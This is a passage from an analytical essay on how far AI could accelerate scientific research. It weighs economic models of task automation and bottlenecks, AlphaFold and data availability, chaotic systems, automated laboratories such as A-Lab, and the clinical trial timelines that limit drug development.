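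Jones assumes that machines already do half of all research tasks. If AI then automates 53 per cent of the human tasks, machines would have to be infinitely productive to reach a tenfold gain. At 60 per cent, they need to be about 100 times as productive as today, and at 80 per cent, about ten times. Beyond the 53 per cent threshold, an AI that is very good at many tasks is therefore worth more than one that is brilliant at a few.

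Automation alone isn't enough either. If machines took over every human task but were no better at them, on average, than today's machines are at theirs, progress would again be only 2.25 times as fast. The machine budget also includes buildings, chemicals and telescopes, which AI can't replace. If AI did only half of the machine tasks and became infinitely good at them, while everything else stayed the same, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

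Even a gain this small would matter a lot if it lasted. Jones calculates that if productivity grew by 2.6 per cent a year instead of 1.8, people's standard of living in 150 years would be 50 times today's. But a gain of that size is far too small to fit decades of research into a few years.

### How many tasks can AI take over?

The speedup depends on the share of research tasks that AI can automate, which differs enormously between fields. Jones expects that superintelligence could multiply progress in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly every task is cognitive, but that gains may be modest in drug development or particle physics, where experiments are a large share of the work. The mathematical results of 2026 fit the prediction for mathematics very well.

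Powerful AI as Amodei defines it does not automatically pass the threshold. It can design an experiment and direct a technician, but if the technician still does the pipetting, that task has not been automated. Jones concludes that if more than half of human research tasks cannot be done on a computer, and θ is −1, then millions of cheap AI geniuses will not produce a tenfold acceleration. Robots would change this, because in the model a task counts as automated whether the machine doing it is thinking or pipetting.

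Researchers could measure the automation share directly. Jones gives the example of PaperBench, which tests whether AI systems can replicate 20 machine learning papers and divides the work into 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best system at the time scored 21 per cent. Models have improved greatly since, so that score is out of date, but the method would work in other fields if somebody drew up the list of tasks.

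Test scores are a poor substitute for measuring the automation share. A test score adds up correct answers, so 98 per cent is an excellent mark. In the 2026 talk *AI in Research & Development*, Jones contrasts this with a rocket, where a fault in the other 2 per cent can destroy everything. If people have to check all of an AI's work to find the errors, the automation share is lower than the score suggests, because checking is then a human task.

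### How good is the estimate of θ?

The table depends heavily on θ being −1. Under Jones's formula, a tenfold gain would require AI to take over about 30 per cent of human tasks if θ were −0.5, but about 68 per cent if it were −2. If θ were above zero, the gain would have no upper limit, because enough of one input could make up for a lack of the others.

Jones takes his value from a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found it was below zero in every one, with a median of about −1. But their estimates are based on how a team's results vary with its members. Even if a weak team member holds back a strong one, instruments may not hold back a laboratory with unlimited analysis to the same degree. Jones acknowledges the difference and argues that the same principles apply, which is plausible but untested.

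He also points out that over five decades the number of calculations a dollar buys has risen by a factor of about 10¹⁷, while productivity across the economy has roughly tripled. A computer takes a minute to invert the matrix for a large statistical analysis, which would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't sped up nearly that much. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones similarly notes that a desktop computer gives each user 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but users are not 100 million times as productive.

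This is good evidence that bottlenecks exist, and it makes a θ above zero hard to believe for research as a whole. It is much weaker evidence about AI. Benjamin Jones's model predicts a modest gain from computers becoming extremely good at arithmetic, which is a narrow set of tasks, but an enormous gain from an AI that can do most tasks.

The most direct test so far is *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), which uses 27 company-years of data on the AI companies OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. AI research needs both researchers' thinking and computing power for experiments. Whitfill and Wu looked at how far the companies shifted towards computing as it became cheaper relative to salaries. A large shift would mean that the two can replace each other, while a small shift would mean that each is a bottleneck for the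 other.

Whitfill and Wu measured this with an elasticity of substitution, on which Jones's θ of −1 corresponds to 0.5 and anything above 1 means that thinking can replace computing. Their first model, which counts total computing power, gave 2.58. Their second, which counts experiments close in size to a company's largest models, gave a figure indistinguishable from zero, meaning that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments. Such experiments have become more expensive as the models have grown. Both estimates assume that every company always used a third as much computing on research as on training, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the second could be badly wrong if that ratio changed. So we can't tell from these data whether thinking is the bottleneck, even in the field where it should be easiest to tell.

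### AI research as a live test

AI systems are also already doing much of the work in AI research, so economists can start to measure the effect on research there. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models a feedback loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI helps find better algorithms. In the model, research keeps accelerating without more staff or training compute if each round of improvement speeds it up enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the next.

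Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close the loop is to sustaining itself using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. They calculate that the loop sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents came out, based on AI engineers' reports of how much they gained from AI, is about 9 per cent per point. By that estimate, from September 2026, AI was speeding up AI research, but not enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. They add that the gain per point has been rising and could soon pass 15 per cent.

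They list several possible bottlenecks: human judgement about which ideas are worth trying, data, and computing power to run experiments, run the AI researchers and train new models. None of these requires a laboratory, so even a wholly digital field can run short of something other than thinking.

### Tasks that disappear and tasks that appear

Jones's model assumes a fixed list of tasks. In the model, AI can do a task faster or take it over from a person, but it can't make the task unnecessary. This is probably the model's biggest weakness, because scientists often make progress by finding a method that removes a slow step. For example, if a simulation becomes accurate enough to replace an experiment, researchers no longer have to wait for the experiment.

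*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) comes closer to this possibility. In its model of AI research, the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by a fixed percentage each time the technology improves by 1 per cent. Progress then moves a field down the table above without anyone deliberately automating it. But the paper explicitly excludes the possibility that a lack of computing power for experiments or training stops the process, so it doesn't show whether the most likely bottleneck would ease.

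New methods may also create tasks for people, such as deciding what to do with far more data than before. Jones credits the economist Bronwyn Hall with the example of particle physics, where computers radically improved key tasks but people still did a large share of the important work. Which effect is larger probably depends on the field, and nobody seems to have measured it.

### Gains that fade

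Jones's multiples describe the first moments after AI improves. Later effects depend on φ, which captures whether discoveries get harder as a field advances. For economic growth and computer chip density, research by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues suggests that discoveries get hard enough that a burst of AI progress would have a larger effect at first than in the long run. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* also lists agriculture and drug development among the fields that have needed much more research labour to keep progress steady, but argues that a large enough automated workforce could overcome this.

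*AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a US think tank, disputes the starting point. It describes work by Fort and her co-authors, who find that the returns to research and development are not falling and that companies turn ideas into growth about as well as before. Instead, they find a slowdown that affects all companies equally, whatever ideas they have. EIG suggests causes such as an ageing population or good ideas spreading more slowly from leading companies to the rest.

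If that is right, each unit of extra thinking still yields as much as it used to, which helps missions that aim at an answer or a working demonstration. Missions that aim at use at scale would gain less, because more ideas would not do much for an economy in which something else keeps companies from growing.

More AI could slow discovery. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) models research as the combination of existing ideas, some closely related and some far apart. AI makes distant combinations easier, but competition and the new opportunities that each discovery opens up can push researchers back towards safer combinations of similar ideas. Past a certain level of automation, this push outweighs the help from AI and knowledge grows more slowly. The result comes from a simulation with chosen parameters, so it shows only that a slowdown is possible.

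### Broad goals have more bottlenecks

Jones describes a "double bottleneck". The slowest tasks in a research project limit its progress, and the sectors that improve most slowly then limit growth across the economy. Farming and computing have become vastly more productive, but a restaurant meal takes about as much work as it did 50 years ago, so people now spend more on meals out than on computers. Similarly, someone whose cancer is cured can still die of heart disease, so a large gain in lifespan requires progress against many diseases at once.

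A mission to find one material or cure one disease faces only the first kind of bottleneck, while a plan to double the human lifespan or end poverty faces both, and its speed depends on the slowest of many research programmes. This is a reason to be more sceptical of the broadest promises than of the narrow ones, even when both rely on the same AI.

### Can intelligence get around the limits?

Amodei accepts that other factors will severely limit what intelligence can do at first, but expects it to find more and more ways around them. AI could develop cell models to replace some animal experiments. It could also help build instruments to collect missing data, improve the clinical trial system, and get more out of each round of experiments so that fewer rounds are needed. In Jones's terms, the automated share of tasks would rise and some tasks would no longer be necessary.

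This is a good answer to anyone who treats the limits in the table above as permanent. It is less helpful for a mission with a deadline, because the workarounds are research projects too. Researchers have to validate a new cell model against real animals before it can replace them, and a bigger accelerator takes years to build. Amodei himself says the key question is how fast this happens and in what order.

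Others think Amodei concedes too much. Readers on the forum LessWrong, in the discussion thread *dario amodei machines of loving grace*, object that he imagines AI staying only somewhat smarter than the best humans for five to ten years, though they see nothing obvious that would stop it there. One argues that AI could put many times more intellectual work into a problem than civilisation has ever put into any topic, and doubts that anyone can be confident a given bottleneck would remain. Another expects AI to develop molecular-scale machines fairly quickly, if physics allows them, and to use them to run experiments much faster. The same reader suggests that even without such machines, human-like robots would be enough to speed up physical experiments at least tenfold.

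Amodei anticipated part of this in a footnote. He expects AI to help build more powerful AI, but thinks the effect on science will be smaller than people imagine, because factors other than intelligence will increasingly limit its speed. The LessWrong readers are right that this is an assumption, and that nobody has shown most of the limits to be fixed. But even if an enormous amount of thinking makes it likely that some way around a bottleneck will turn up, we would still know little about when. Molecular machines, for example, would need a long series of experiments before they could speed up any others.

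The case for robots is stronger, because robots require no new science and laboratory work is a major reason the automation share is low. The tenfold figure is a guess, though. Robots can work through the night and run hundreds of experiments side by side, but if each experiment depends on the result of the last and the cells need two weeks to grow, ten rounds will still take 20 weeks.

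## Missing data, unpredictable systems and automated laboratories

The supply premise concerns everything that research needs besides thinking, and data usually run short first. How much a shortage matters depends on whether the missing data already exist in somebody's files, would have to come from new experiments, or cannot be measured with any existing instrument.

### Where the missing data are

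Researchers mostly publish the experiments that worked and leave the failures in notebooks, where no model can learn from them. *Scaling Science* (Ding, 2026) illustrates the value of such failures with a model that chemists trained on old records of crystal-growing reactions, including failed ones. The conditions the model recommended succeeded 89 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for conditions that human experts picked.

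Companies also hold a lot of unpublished data. For a 2024 contest in predicting molecular structures, the drug companies Roche and Idorsia supplied 228 structures of proteins with drug-like molecules attached, the first such sets the organisers had obtained from industry (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*). In *How Can AI Accelerate Science, and How Can Our Government Help?*, Mitchell proposes common data formats, a shared repository for each field and a study of what would persuade scientists and companies to contribute. None of these steps needs new science, and a mission director can make sharing a condition of funding.

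Researchers can't answer some questions with existing data, however well people share the data. Health records show which treatments and outcomes occur together, but they don't reliably show which treatments cause which outcomes, so medicine still needs trials.

Other data don't exist yet, but current instruments could collect them. For example, antibodies bind their targets with flexible loops, and Ding notes that databases contain too few structures of these loops for models to predict them well. Laboratories know how to measure more of them, but this takes time and money.

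Particle physicists want data that no present instrument can gather. A collider can create a particle only if the collision carries enough energy, so the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN can't produce particles above a certain mass. Rare effects are hard to measure for a different reason. Random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of events, so measuring something ten times more precisely takes a hundred times as many collisions. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that testing new theories in particle physics depends on facilities like the LHC. CERN's proposed successor, a ring about 91 kilometres around, would not start operating before the 2040s. AI may extract more from existing collision data, but it can't deduce what experiments at the next collider would find.

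### AlphaFold and the Protein Data Bank

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the best example of what AI can do once the data exist. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional structure, which largely determines what the protein does. Reading the order of the amino acids, called the sequence, is easy, but working out the structure by experiment takes months to years for a single protein. For more than 50 years, researchers tried to compute the structure from the sequence instead. Simulating the physics of folding proved too slow and inaccurate, even for moderately sized proteins.

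The data eventually used to solve the problem began to accumulate in 1971, when the Protein Data Bank opened with seven structures. *The data universe of structural biology* reports that scientists already thought such data could help with prediction, and that depositing a structure was at first voluntary. Journals and funders later required it, according to *FAIR data for optical tweezers experiments*. The archive held nearly 200,000 structures by 2022, and *Reformulation of the protein databank for real-time search of geometrical attributes* counts 238,089 in June 2025. *PDBe and PDBe‐KB* estimates that producing all the structures again would cost around $19 billion, or very roughly $100,000 each, and states that AlphaFold would have been impossible without them.

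AlphaFold also uses the sequences of related proteins in different species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other. Positions that change together during evolution are therefore probably close in space, even if they are far apart along the chain.

Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe how the system combines the two:

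1. It searches databases for related sequences and lines them up. One of these databases covers more than two billion sequences.
2. A neural network builds a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids, and repeatedly adjusts the entries so that they fit together in three dimensions. (If A is near B and B is near C, A cannot be far from C.)
3. A second network places all the amino acids at a single point and then moves and turns each one until a structure emerges. The system feeds the result back through both networks several times.
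4. It gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100.

Jumper and colleagues trained the networks on structures released by April 2018. They then used the system to predict structures for about 350,000 other sequences, kept the predictions with the highest confidence, and trained it again on these and the real structures. A training run took about 11 days, whereas collecting the structures had taken nearly 50 years.

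AlphaFold's success is unusually hard to dispute because it was tested in CASP, a blind contest held every two years since 1994. Experimenters who have solved a protein's structure but not yet published it give the organisers the protein's sequence. Entrants usually have about three weeks to predict the structure, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental result. Entrants can't look up the answers or choose easy problems. In the 2020 round, AlphaFold's median error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), which is less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best method's median error was 2.8 ångströms.

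Predicting a protein's structure typically takes minutes, and predictions are now available for 200 million sequences. By contrast, in 2021 only 35 per cent of human proteins had any entry in the Protein Data Bank, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, and many of those entries covered only part of the protein.

This is strong evidence that AI can turn a good data set into an answer very quickly, but much weaker evidence that it can do without one. An AI in 1971 would have had seven structures to learn from. It might have found another route, such as better physical simulation, but nobody has yet made that work as well. Thousands of laboratories filled the Protein Data Bank while pursuing their own questions, with no deadline, so it wasn't a research mission either.

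### What AlphaFold did not solve

The contest can measure little further progress on single proteins. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found almost no improvement between the 2022 and 2024 rounds, and think most predictions already match experiment about as closely as experimental error allows. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* calls the problem "nearly solved" for single domains, the compact units that make up larger proteins.

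AlphaFold's predictions can still be wrong in their details. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) compared 102 predictions directly with X-ray data. Where AlphaFold had at least moderate confidence, 20 per cent of side chains (the parts of amino acids that stick out from the protein's backbone) were in a different position from the published structure, and 7 per cent clearly contradicted the data. When experimenters crystallise the same protein in two different ways, the equivalent figures are 6 and 2 per cent. Even where AlphaFold was most confident, a tenth of its positions were off by more than 2 ångströms. These errors matter for drug design because drugs often bind to side chains. Later versions of AlphaFold are only modestly better.

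The structures of proteins bound to one another are harder to predict. *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* reports that half of the complexes in the 2024 round got only partially good predictions, and that more than 30 per cent were very difficult. Antibodies bound to their targets are a particular problem because an antibody and a virus don't evolve together over millions of years as two parts of one organism do, so their sequences contain few clues to where they touch.

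Researchers have tried much the same methods on RNA, a relative of DNA that also folds into complicated shapes. In the 2024 round, almost all predictions for RNA were poor unless a similar structure was already known, and deep learning did no better than older methods. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the kind of AI that succeeded on proteins failed on RNA mainly because the Protein Data Bank contains far fewer RNA structures, though RNA may simply be a harder problem.

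CASP (2026) chose categories for its 2026 round from areas where deep learning still fell short, including antibodies, RNA and molecules that switch between shapes. Xinhua reported on 30 November that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several of these categories, including antibody complexes. The team ran several prediction programs and selected the best of the resulting structures. However, a first-place ranking does not show how closely the team's predictions matched the experimental results.

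### Systems that nobody can predict for long

More data can bring surprisingly little benefit if the system is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Suppose a measurement of the starting state is off by δ, and the error becomes e (about 2.72) times larger in every period τ. After a time t the error is

δ × e^(t/τ)

If a forecast is useful until its error reaches some limit Δ, it lasts for

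T = τ × ln(Δ/δ)

A forecast's length grows only with the logarithm of the precision with which the starting state is measured. Measuring that state a million times more precisely extends the forecast by τ × ln(1,000,000), or about 14 error-growth times, regardless of how long the original forecast lasted.

In 1989, for example, the astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated that errors in the orbits of the inner planets grow by a factor of e about every five million years. At that rate, an error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today grows to the distance from the Earth to the Sun in about 115 million years. Reducing the initial error to 15 micrometres, less than the width of a hair, would extend that time only to about 184 million years.

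AI has much less room to improve weather forecasts. Mitchell hopes it will extend them "much further into the future", but Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that cutting the error in a forecast's starting conditions to a tenth of today's level would extend day-to-day forecasts by at most about five days. Reducing that error further would probably add less, because errors grow faster in small features such as thunderstorms than in large weather systems. A better AI model can get closer to the limit with far less computation than a conventional simulation, but it can't remove the limit.

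### Wolfram's broader argument

The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram thinks there are obstacles besides chaos. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, he asks whether AI could answer every remaining scientific question, and his answer is "inevitably and firmly no".

Wolfram starts by treating everything that happens in nature as a computation. A planet's motion is a simple one, since a formula gives its approximate position next year without going through every day in between. But he holds that many systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what they will do is to work through every step. In his view, an AI is just another computer, so it cannot skip those steps either. This applies even if the AI knows the system's rules perfectly and has measured its starting state exactly, which is why the argument goes further than the one from chaos.

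Wolfram also ran a small test with a cellular automaton, a row of cells that change colour step by step according to a simple rule. He trained a neural network on 32 million examples of one automaton's behaviour and had it predict how new examples would continue. It predicted simple patterns well and complicated ones poorly. The network had only about 800,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the test is weak evidence about what a large model could do. Wolfram's general argument rests instead on his "Principle of Computational Equivalence", an unproven hypothesis.

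Even if the principle is true, it only rules out solving everything, which no mission needs to do. Wolfram accepts that irreducible systems always contain "pockets" of reducibility, where shortcuts exist, and that science has mostly worked within them. AlphaFold seems to use one. It predicts a protein's final shape without simulating how the protein folds over time.

Useful goals also seldom require an exact prediction. An aircraft designer needs a wing that copes with turbulence, not the path of every eddy, and a doctor needs a drug that works in most patients. Frequent measurements and small corrections often let people control a system that they can't predict far ahead. Unpredictability rules out only missions that aim to produce a precise long-range forecast, such as the track of a particular storm two months ahead.

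Wolfram's argument does make data more important, though. *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery* (Duraisamy, 2025) argues that researchers usually can't deduce where the shortcuts are and have to find them through experiments. Even an AI that is excellent at spotting patterns needs someone to run those experiments.

### Data made to order

Scientists can build a data set deliberately instead of waiting 50 years for one to accumulate by accident. Ding describes one project that made about 776,000 measurements of how stable folded proteins are, all under the same conditions. Another, called Ribonanza, collected chemical measurements on about two million RNA sequences.

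Such projects work best when a cheap measurement captures what the model needs, because millions of cheap data points can't always replace thousands of expensive ones. Ribonanza's measurements show which parts of an RNA molecule are exposed to a chemical, but not where each atom is, and predictions of RNA's three-dimensional structure were still poor in 2024.

An automated laboratory can produce data continuously and choose what to measure next. People set the goal, such as a stronger alloy or a more active catalyst, and the range of ingredients to try. The laboratory then repeats a cycle:

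1. Software selects a batch of experiments. It commonly uses Bayesian optimisation, in which a statistical model predicts the result of each untested recipe and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. The software favours recipes that look good or that the model knows little about.
2. Robots weigh and mix the ingredients, process them and carry the samples to measuring instruments.
3. Software analyses the measurements and updates the model, and the cycle starts again.

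AZoRobotics' *AI-Powered Robotic Laboratory Paves the Way for Discovering Next-Generation Heat-Resistant Coatings* (2026) describes a laboratory that automates everything from measuring powders to removing finished samples from a high-temperature furnace. Other systems design and test proteins or mix battery electrolytes. The software can also select an experiment because it will be informative, even if it is unlikely to give the best result.

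### How fast automated laboratories are

*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) collects measured speeds from published work, some of which appear below.

| Task | Automated | Conventional | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical experiments, 16 samples at a time | 688 in 8 days | About half a day each | About 40 times |
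| Isolating bacterial colonies | 2,000 an hour | Not given | More than 20 times |
| Making a set of 20 compounds | 72 hours | 120 hours | 1.7 times |
| A whole protein engineering project | 6 months | 6–12 months | 1–2 times |

A mobile robot at the University of Liverpool ran the 688 experiments to look for catalysts that use light to produce hydrogen from water. It found a mixture six times as active as the ones it started with. But the fortyfold speedup comes mostly from running experiments side by side and through the night. If all 16 places were full each time, the robot ran 43 batches in 192 hours, or one every four and a half hours. A person would need half a day for one experiment, so the robot completed each batch less than three times as fast. A project that has to run its experiments one after another would gain only this smaller speedup.

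The protein engineering project lost much of its time to delays such as shipping. Its developers think better planning could shorten the project to two months, and continuous operation could shorten it to one or two weeks. The robots were therefore not the slowest part, and a mission could save more time by putting all the equipment in one building than by buying faster robots.

Hebenstreit and colleagues estimate that future AI could speed up physical laboratory tasks by up to 25 times. The eight senior biomedical researchers they consulted doubted that experiments would speed up so much.

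### The A-Lab dispute

A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, is the best-known automated laboratory and also the most disputed. In 2023, Nathan Szymanski and colleagues reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days of continuous operation. The targets came from databases of computer-predicted crystals, and the report presented the products as new materials.

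A-Lab's software took its first recipes from a model trained on published syntheses. Robots mixed the powders, heated them and took an X-ray pattern of each product. Other software identified the compounds in the product from that pattern. If less than half of the product was the intended compound, A-Lab's software tried a different recipe.

Josh Leeman, Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues examined each claimed success and concluded in 2024 that none was a new material. They found that the software had often misread the X-ray patterns. The predictions also placed each element in its own fixed positions in the crystal, but in real crystals similar elements often share positions at random. About two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds with this kind of disorder. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, accepted that a person could have analysed the patterns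 better, but said the aim was to show what a laboratory could do on its own.

The critics have the better case on novelty. Their objections don't undermine the claim that robots can mix and heat powders for 17 days without human hands, which is useful in itself. But an automated laboratory whose software misinterprets measurements can produce wrong data as fast as right data, and any model trained on those data inherits the errors. A-Lab's weak step was interpretation, which today's much stronger AI models may well do better. This is easy to test by having experienced crystallographers analyse a sample of the same patterns without seeing the software's answers.

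### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer laboratories collect more data from each experiment. In 2025 Milad Abolhasani's group at North Carolina State University reported collecting at least ten times as much data by continuously changing a flowing chemical mixture and measuring it every half-second. Earlier systems waited for each reaction to settle before taking a single measurement.

Language models can also run the cycle. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 reactions for Ginkgo's automated laboratory and cut the cost of making a protein outside living cells by 40 per cent. This is one of the clearest practical gains from such a system so far. However, the cost reduction was for one standard test protein, and the reactions were run in only six rounds, so GPT-5 had few opportunities to adjust its designs in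 response to results.

AI may also reduce the large amount of skilled work needed to set up an automated laboratory. A University of Toronto team has built a system that automatically makes a virtual copy of a laboratory and has used it to carry out real chemistry, according to the technology outlet DeepTech (2026). *Automated Lab Speeds Up Material Development* describes a new platform at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany that will work through thousands of variants of materials for thin-film solar cells.

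Automated laboratories now run around the clock on problems from batteries to cancer therapies, but they still need someone on call when they go wrong, as the title of Sisson's *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (2026) indicates.

### Where automated laboratories do not help

Automated laboratories work best when samples are small, cheap and similar, the procedure is standard, and an instrument can measure the result within minutes or hours. Much of chemistry, materials science and protein engineering fits this description. In these fields the supply premise looks fairly strong, at least up to a working demonstration, if someone pays for enough robots and checks the analysis.

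Automated laboratories are little help in studying events that happen once or rarely. Astronomers can't trigger another supernova in a nearby galaxy, and epidemiologists can't rerun an epidemic with one condition changed. Robots also can't speed up slow processes, such as ageing in mice.

Large facilities are the hardest case because they are expensive to duplicate. A chemist who needs more data can buy a second robot, but a physicist has to compete with thousands of others for time on one collider. Tomašev and colleagues expect AI to make this competition worse, because with AI it takes almost no effort to propose an experiment, but running one is no cheaper than before.

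## Medicine: what can be shortened and what cannot

Advocates of AI research missions mention curing diseases more often than any other goal. This goal is a hard test of the supply premise, because medical research needs volunteers and enough time to see how a treatment affects them. Patients need an approved drug, since doctors can't prescribe a molecule that only shows promise.

### From a target to an approved drug

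Most drugs act on a target, usually a protein that plays a part in the disease. Researchers choose a target, look for molecules that bind to it, and alter the best ones until one is potent, reaches the right tissue and looks safe in cells and animals. According to Hebenstreit and colleagues, it usually takes five to six years or more from the start of this work to reach a candidate for preclinical testing.

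Trials in people follow. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes typical study lengths and pass rates, which AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* collects. The US trade association BIO measured how long drugs spent in each stage between 2011 and 2020, including the planning and waiting between studies.

| Stage | What it tests | Length of study (FDA) | Average time in stage (BIO) | Share that moves on (FDA) |
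|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Safety and dose, in 20–100 people | Several months | 2.3 years | About 70% |
| Phase 2 | Whether the drug seems to work, in up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | 3.6 years | About 33% |
| Phase 3 | Whether it beats the alternative, in 300–3,000 patients | 1–4 years | 3.3 years | 25–30% |
| Review | Whether the benefits outweigh the risks | Not given | 1.3 years | Not given |

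Multiplying the FDA's pass rates for the three phases gives an overall pass rate of about 6 drugs in 100. BIO found a lower pass rate in Phase 1 (52 per cent) and a much higher one in Phase 3 (58 per cent), but a similar overall rate, with about 8 in 100 drugs reaching approval. BIO's lowest pass rate was in Phase 2, at 29 per cent.

These stages are on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must happen in order, which determines the shortest time a project can take. A company needs Phase 2 results to choose the dose and the patients for Phase 3. It can build a factory or draft its application while the trials run, so speeding up those jobs saves little time.

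Suppose discovery takes five years, and trials and review take seven. If AI makes discovery 25 times faster, the five years shrink to about ten weeks, but the total falls only from 12 years to 7.2, as Amdahl's law predicts. The next table repeats the calculation with five and a half years of discovery and the durations above. The FDA rows use six months for "several months" and add six months for a fast review.

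| Trials and review | Total today | Total with discovery 25 times faster | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's shortest studies, 2.5 years | 8 years | 2.7 years | 2.9 times |
| FDA's longest studies, 7 years | 12.5 years | 7.2 years | 1.7 times |
| BIO's averages, 10.5 years | 16 years | 10.7 years | 1.5 times |

BIO's averages are the most realistic of the three because they include the gaps between studies. By those averages, more than ten years of work would remain even if discovery were instant.

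### How fast the laboratory work could go

A 25-fold speedup of discovery is optimistic. Hebenstreit and colleagues split a biomedical research project into nine tasks, only one of which, running the experiments, is physical work. The others are reviewing the literature, forming hypotheses, designing experiments, getting ethics approval and permits, analysing data, interpreting results, writing the paper and getting it published.

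Hebenstreit and colleagues then collected 20 measured or estimated speedups from 16 publications. Most fell into either a low group, below 3 times, or a high group, above 10 times for physical tasks and above 50 times for cognitive ones. They used the low group to estimate a speedup of about 2 times for both kinds of task with current AI, and the high group to estimate speedups of 25 times for physical tasks and 100 times for cognitive ones with future AI.

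The high figures come from narrow tasks. One system wrote a Wikipedia-style article in eight minutes, a task that takes human editors 10 to 40 hours. Another finished a routine analysis of gene activity in five minutes, compared with 10 to 12 hours at a specialist facility. No one has shown that a whole laboratory project can be done 100 times faster, and developers have a reason to publish their best numbers.

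To move from individual tasks to whole projects, Hebenstreit and colleagues apply the logic of Amdahl's law to a three-year project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of laboratory work, including three spent waiting for cells or animals. At the highest speeds, the cognitive work takes about a week and the other nine months of laboratory work take 11 days. The three months of waiting do not get shorter, so the whole project takes 3.6 months, a tenth of the original time.

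That result depends heavily on the three months. If none of the laboratory work could go faster, the project would take just over a year, a threefold gain. Ethics committee approval takes 50 to 138 days on average, depending on the study. If it still took that long, the tenfold gain would fall to between four and seven times.

Hebenstreit and colleagues consulted eight senior researchers, who compared the highest estimates with projects they had led. Seven of the eight thought the estimates for forming hypotheses and running experiments were too high, and all seven who answered about designing experiments thought that estimate was too high too. They found large gains more plausible for paperwork, such as ethics approval. All eight expected the time scientists need to absorb new tools to be at least a moderate limit.

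Eight people is a very small sample, and researchers may underrate a machine that does work they take pride in. But some of their objections don't depend on how good the AI is. One of them pointed out that a study of an effect three months after treatment takes at least three months.

### Amodei's case for better tools

Amodei argues that more than half of progress in biology comes from a tiny number of discoveries, perhaps one a year. Most of them are ways to measure living things precisely or to change them at will. His examples include CRISPR gene editing, genome sequencing, advanced microscopes, mRNA vaccines and CAR-T, a therapy that reprograms a patient's immune cells to attack a cancer. Such tools speed up everything biologists later use them for.

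His tenfold speed-up applies to the discovery of such tools and is based on the shortage of talent he sees in biology. Many of these tools don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue hundreds at once. He concludes that 50 to 100 years of biological progress could happen in five to ten years.

CRISPR also shows how long a tool can take to reach patients. Researchers showed in 2012 that it could cut DNA at a chosen place, and regulators approved the first treatment based on it in late 2023. If an AI had suggested the idea in 1990, patients would have benefited much earlier, but finding ten such tools at once would not by itself have shortened the 11 years between that demonstration and approval.

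Amodei answers that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, and it takes a huge study to distinguish that from chance. The statistics support him, because the number of patients needed to detect an effect falls with the square of the effect's size. A trial of a drug with ten times the effect needs about a hundredth as many patients.

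Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, is a good test of this argument. In two Phase 3 trials, about 70 per cent of patients on the pill had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with about 12 per cent on a placebo. A few dozen patients would usually be enough to detect a difference that large. Yet Takeda's results cover nearly 3,000 patients, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

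Safety is a large part of the reason. If a side effect strikes one patient in 1,000, about 3,000 people have to take the drug for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it once. A more effective drug has to be tested on just as many people, but its benefits can justify more risk. Patients with a fatal disease may reasonably take a cure with unknown rare side effects, but people with psoriasis have less reason to.

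Amodei thinks a drug that works really well could go from start to finish in about a year, and points out that Covid vaccines took nine months. This is plausible for a fast-spreading infection, because a trial soon shows who falls ill. It is much less plausible for a disease that develops over years.

### Why drugs became more expensive to find

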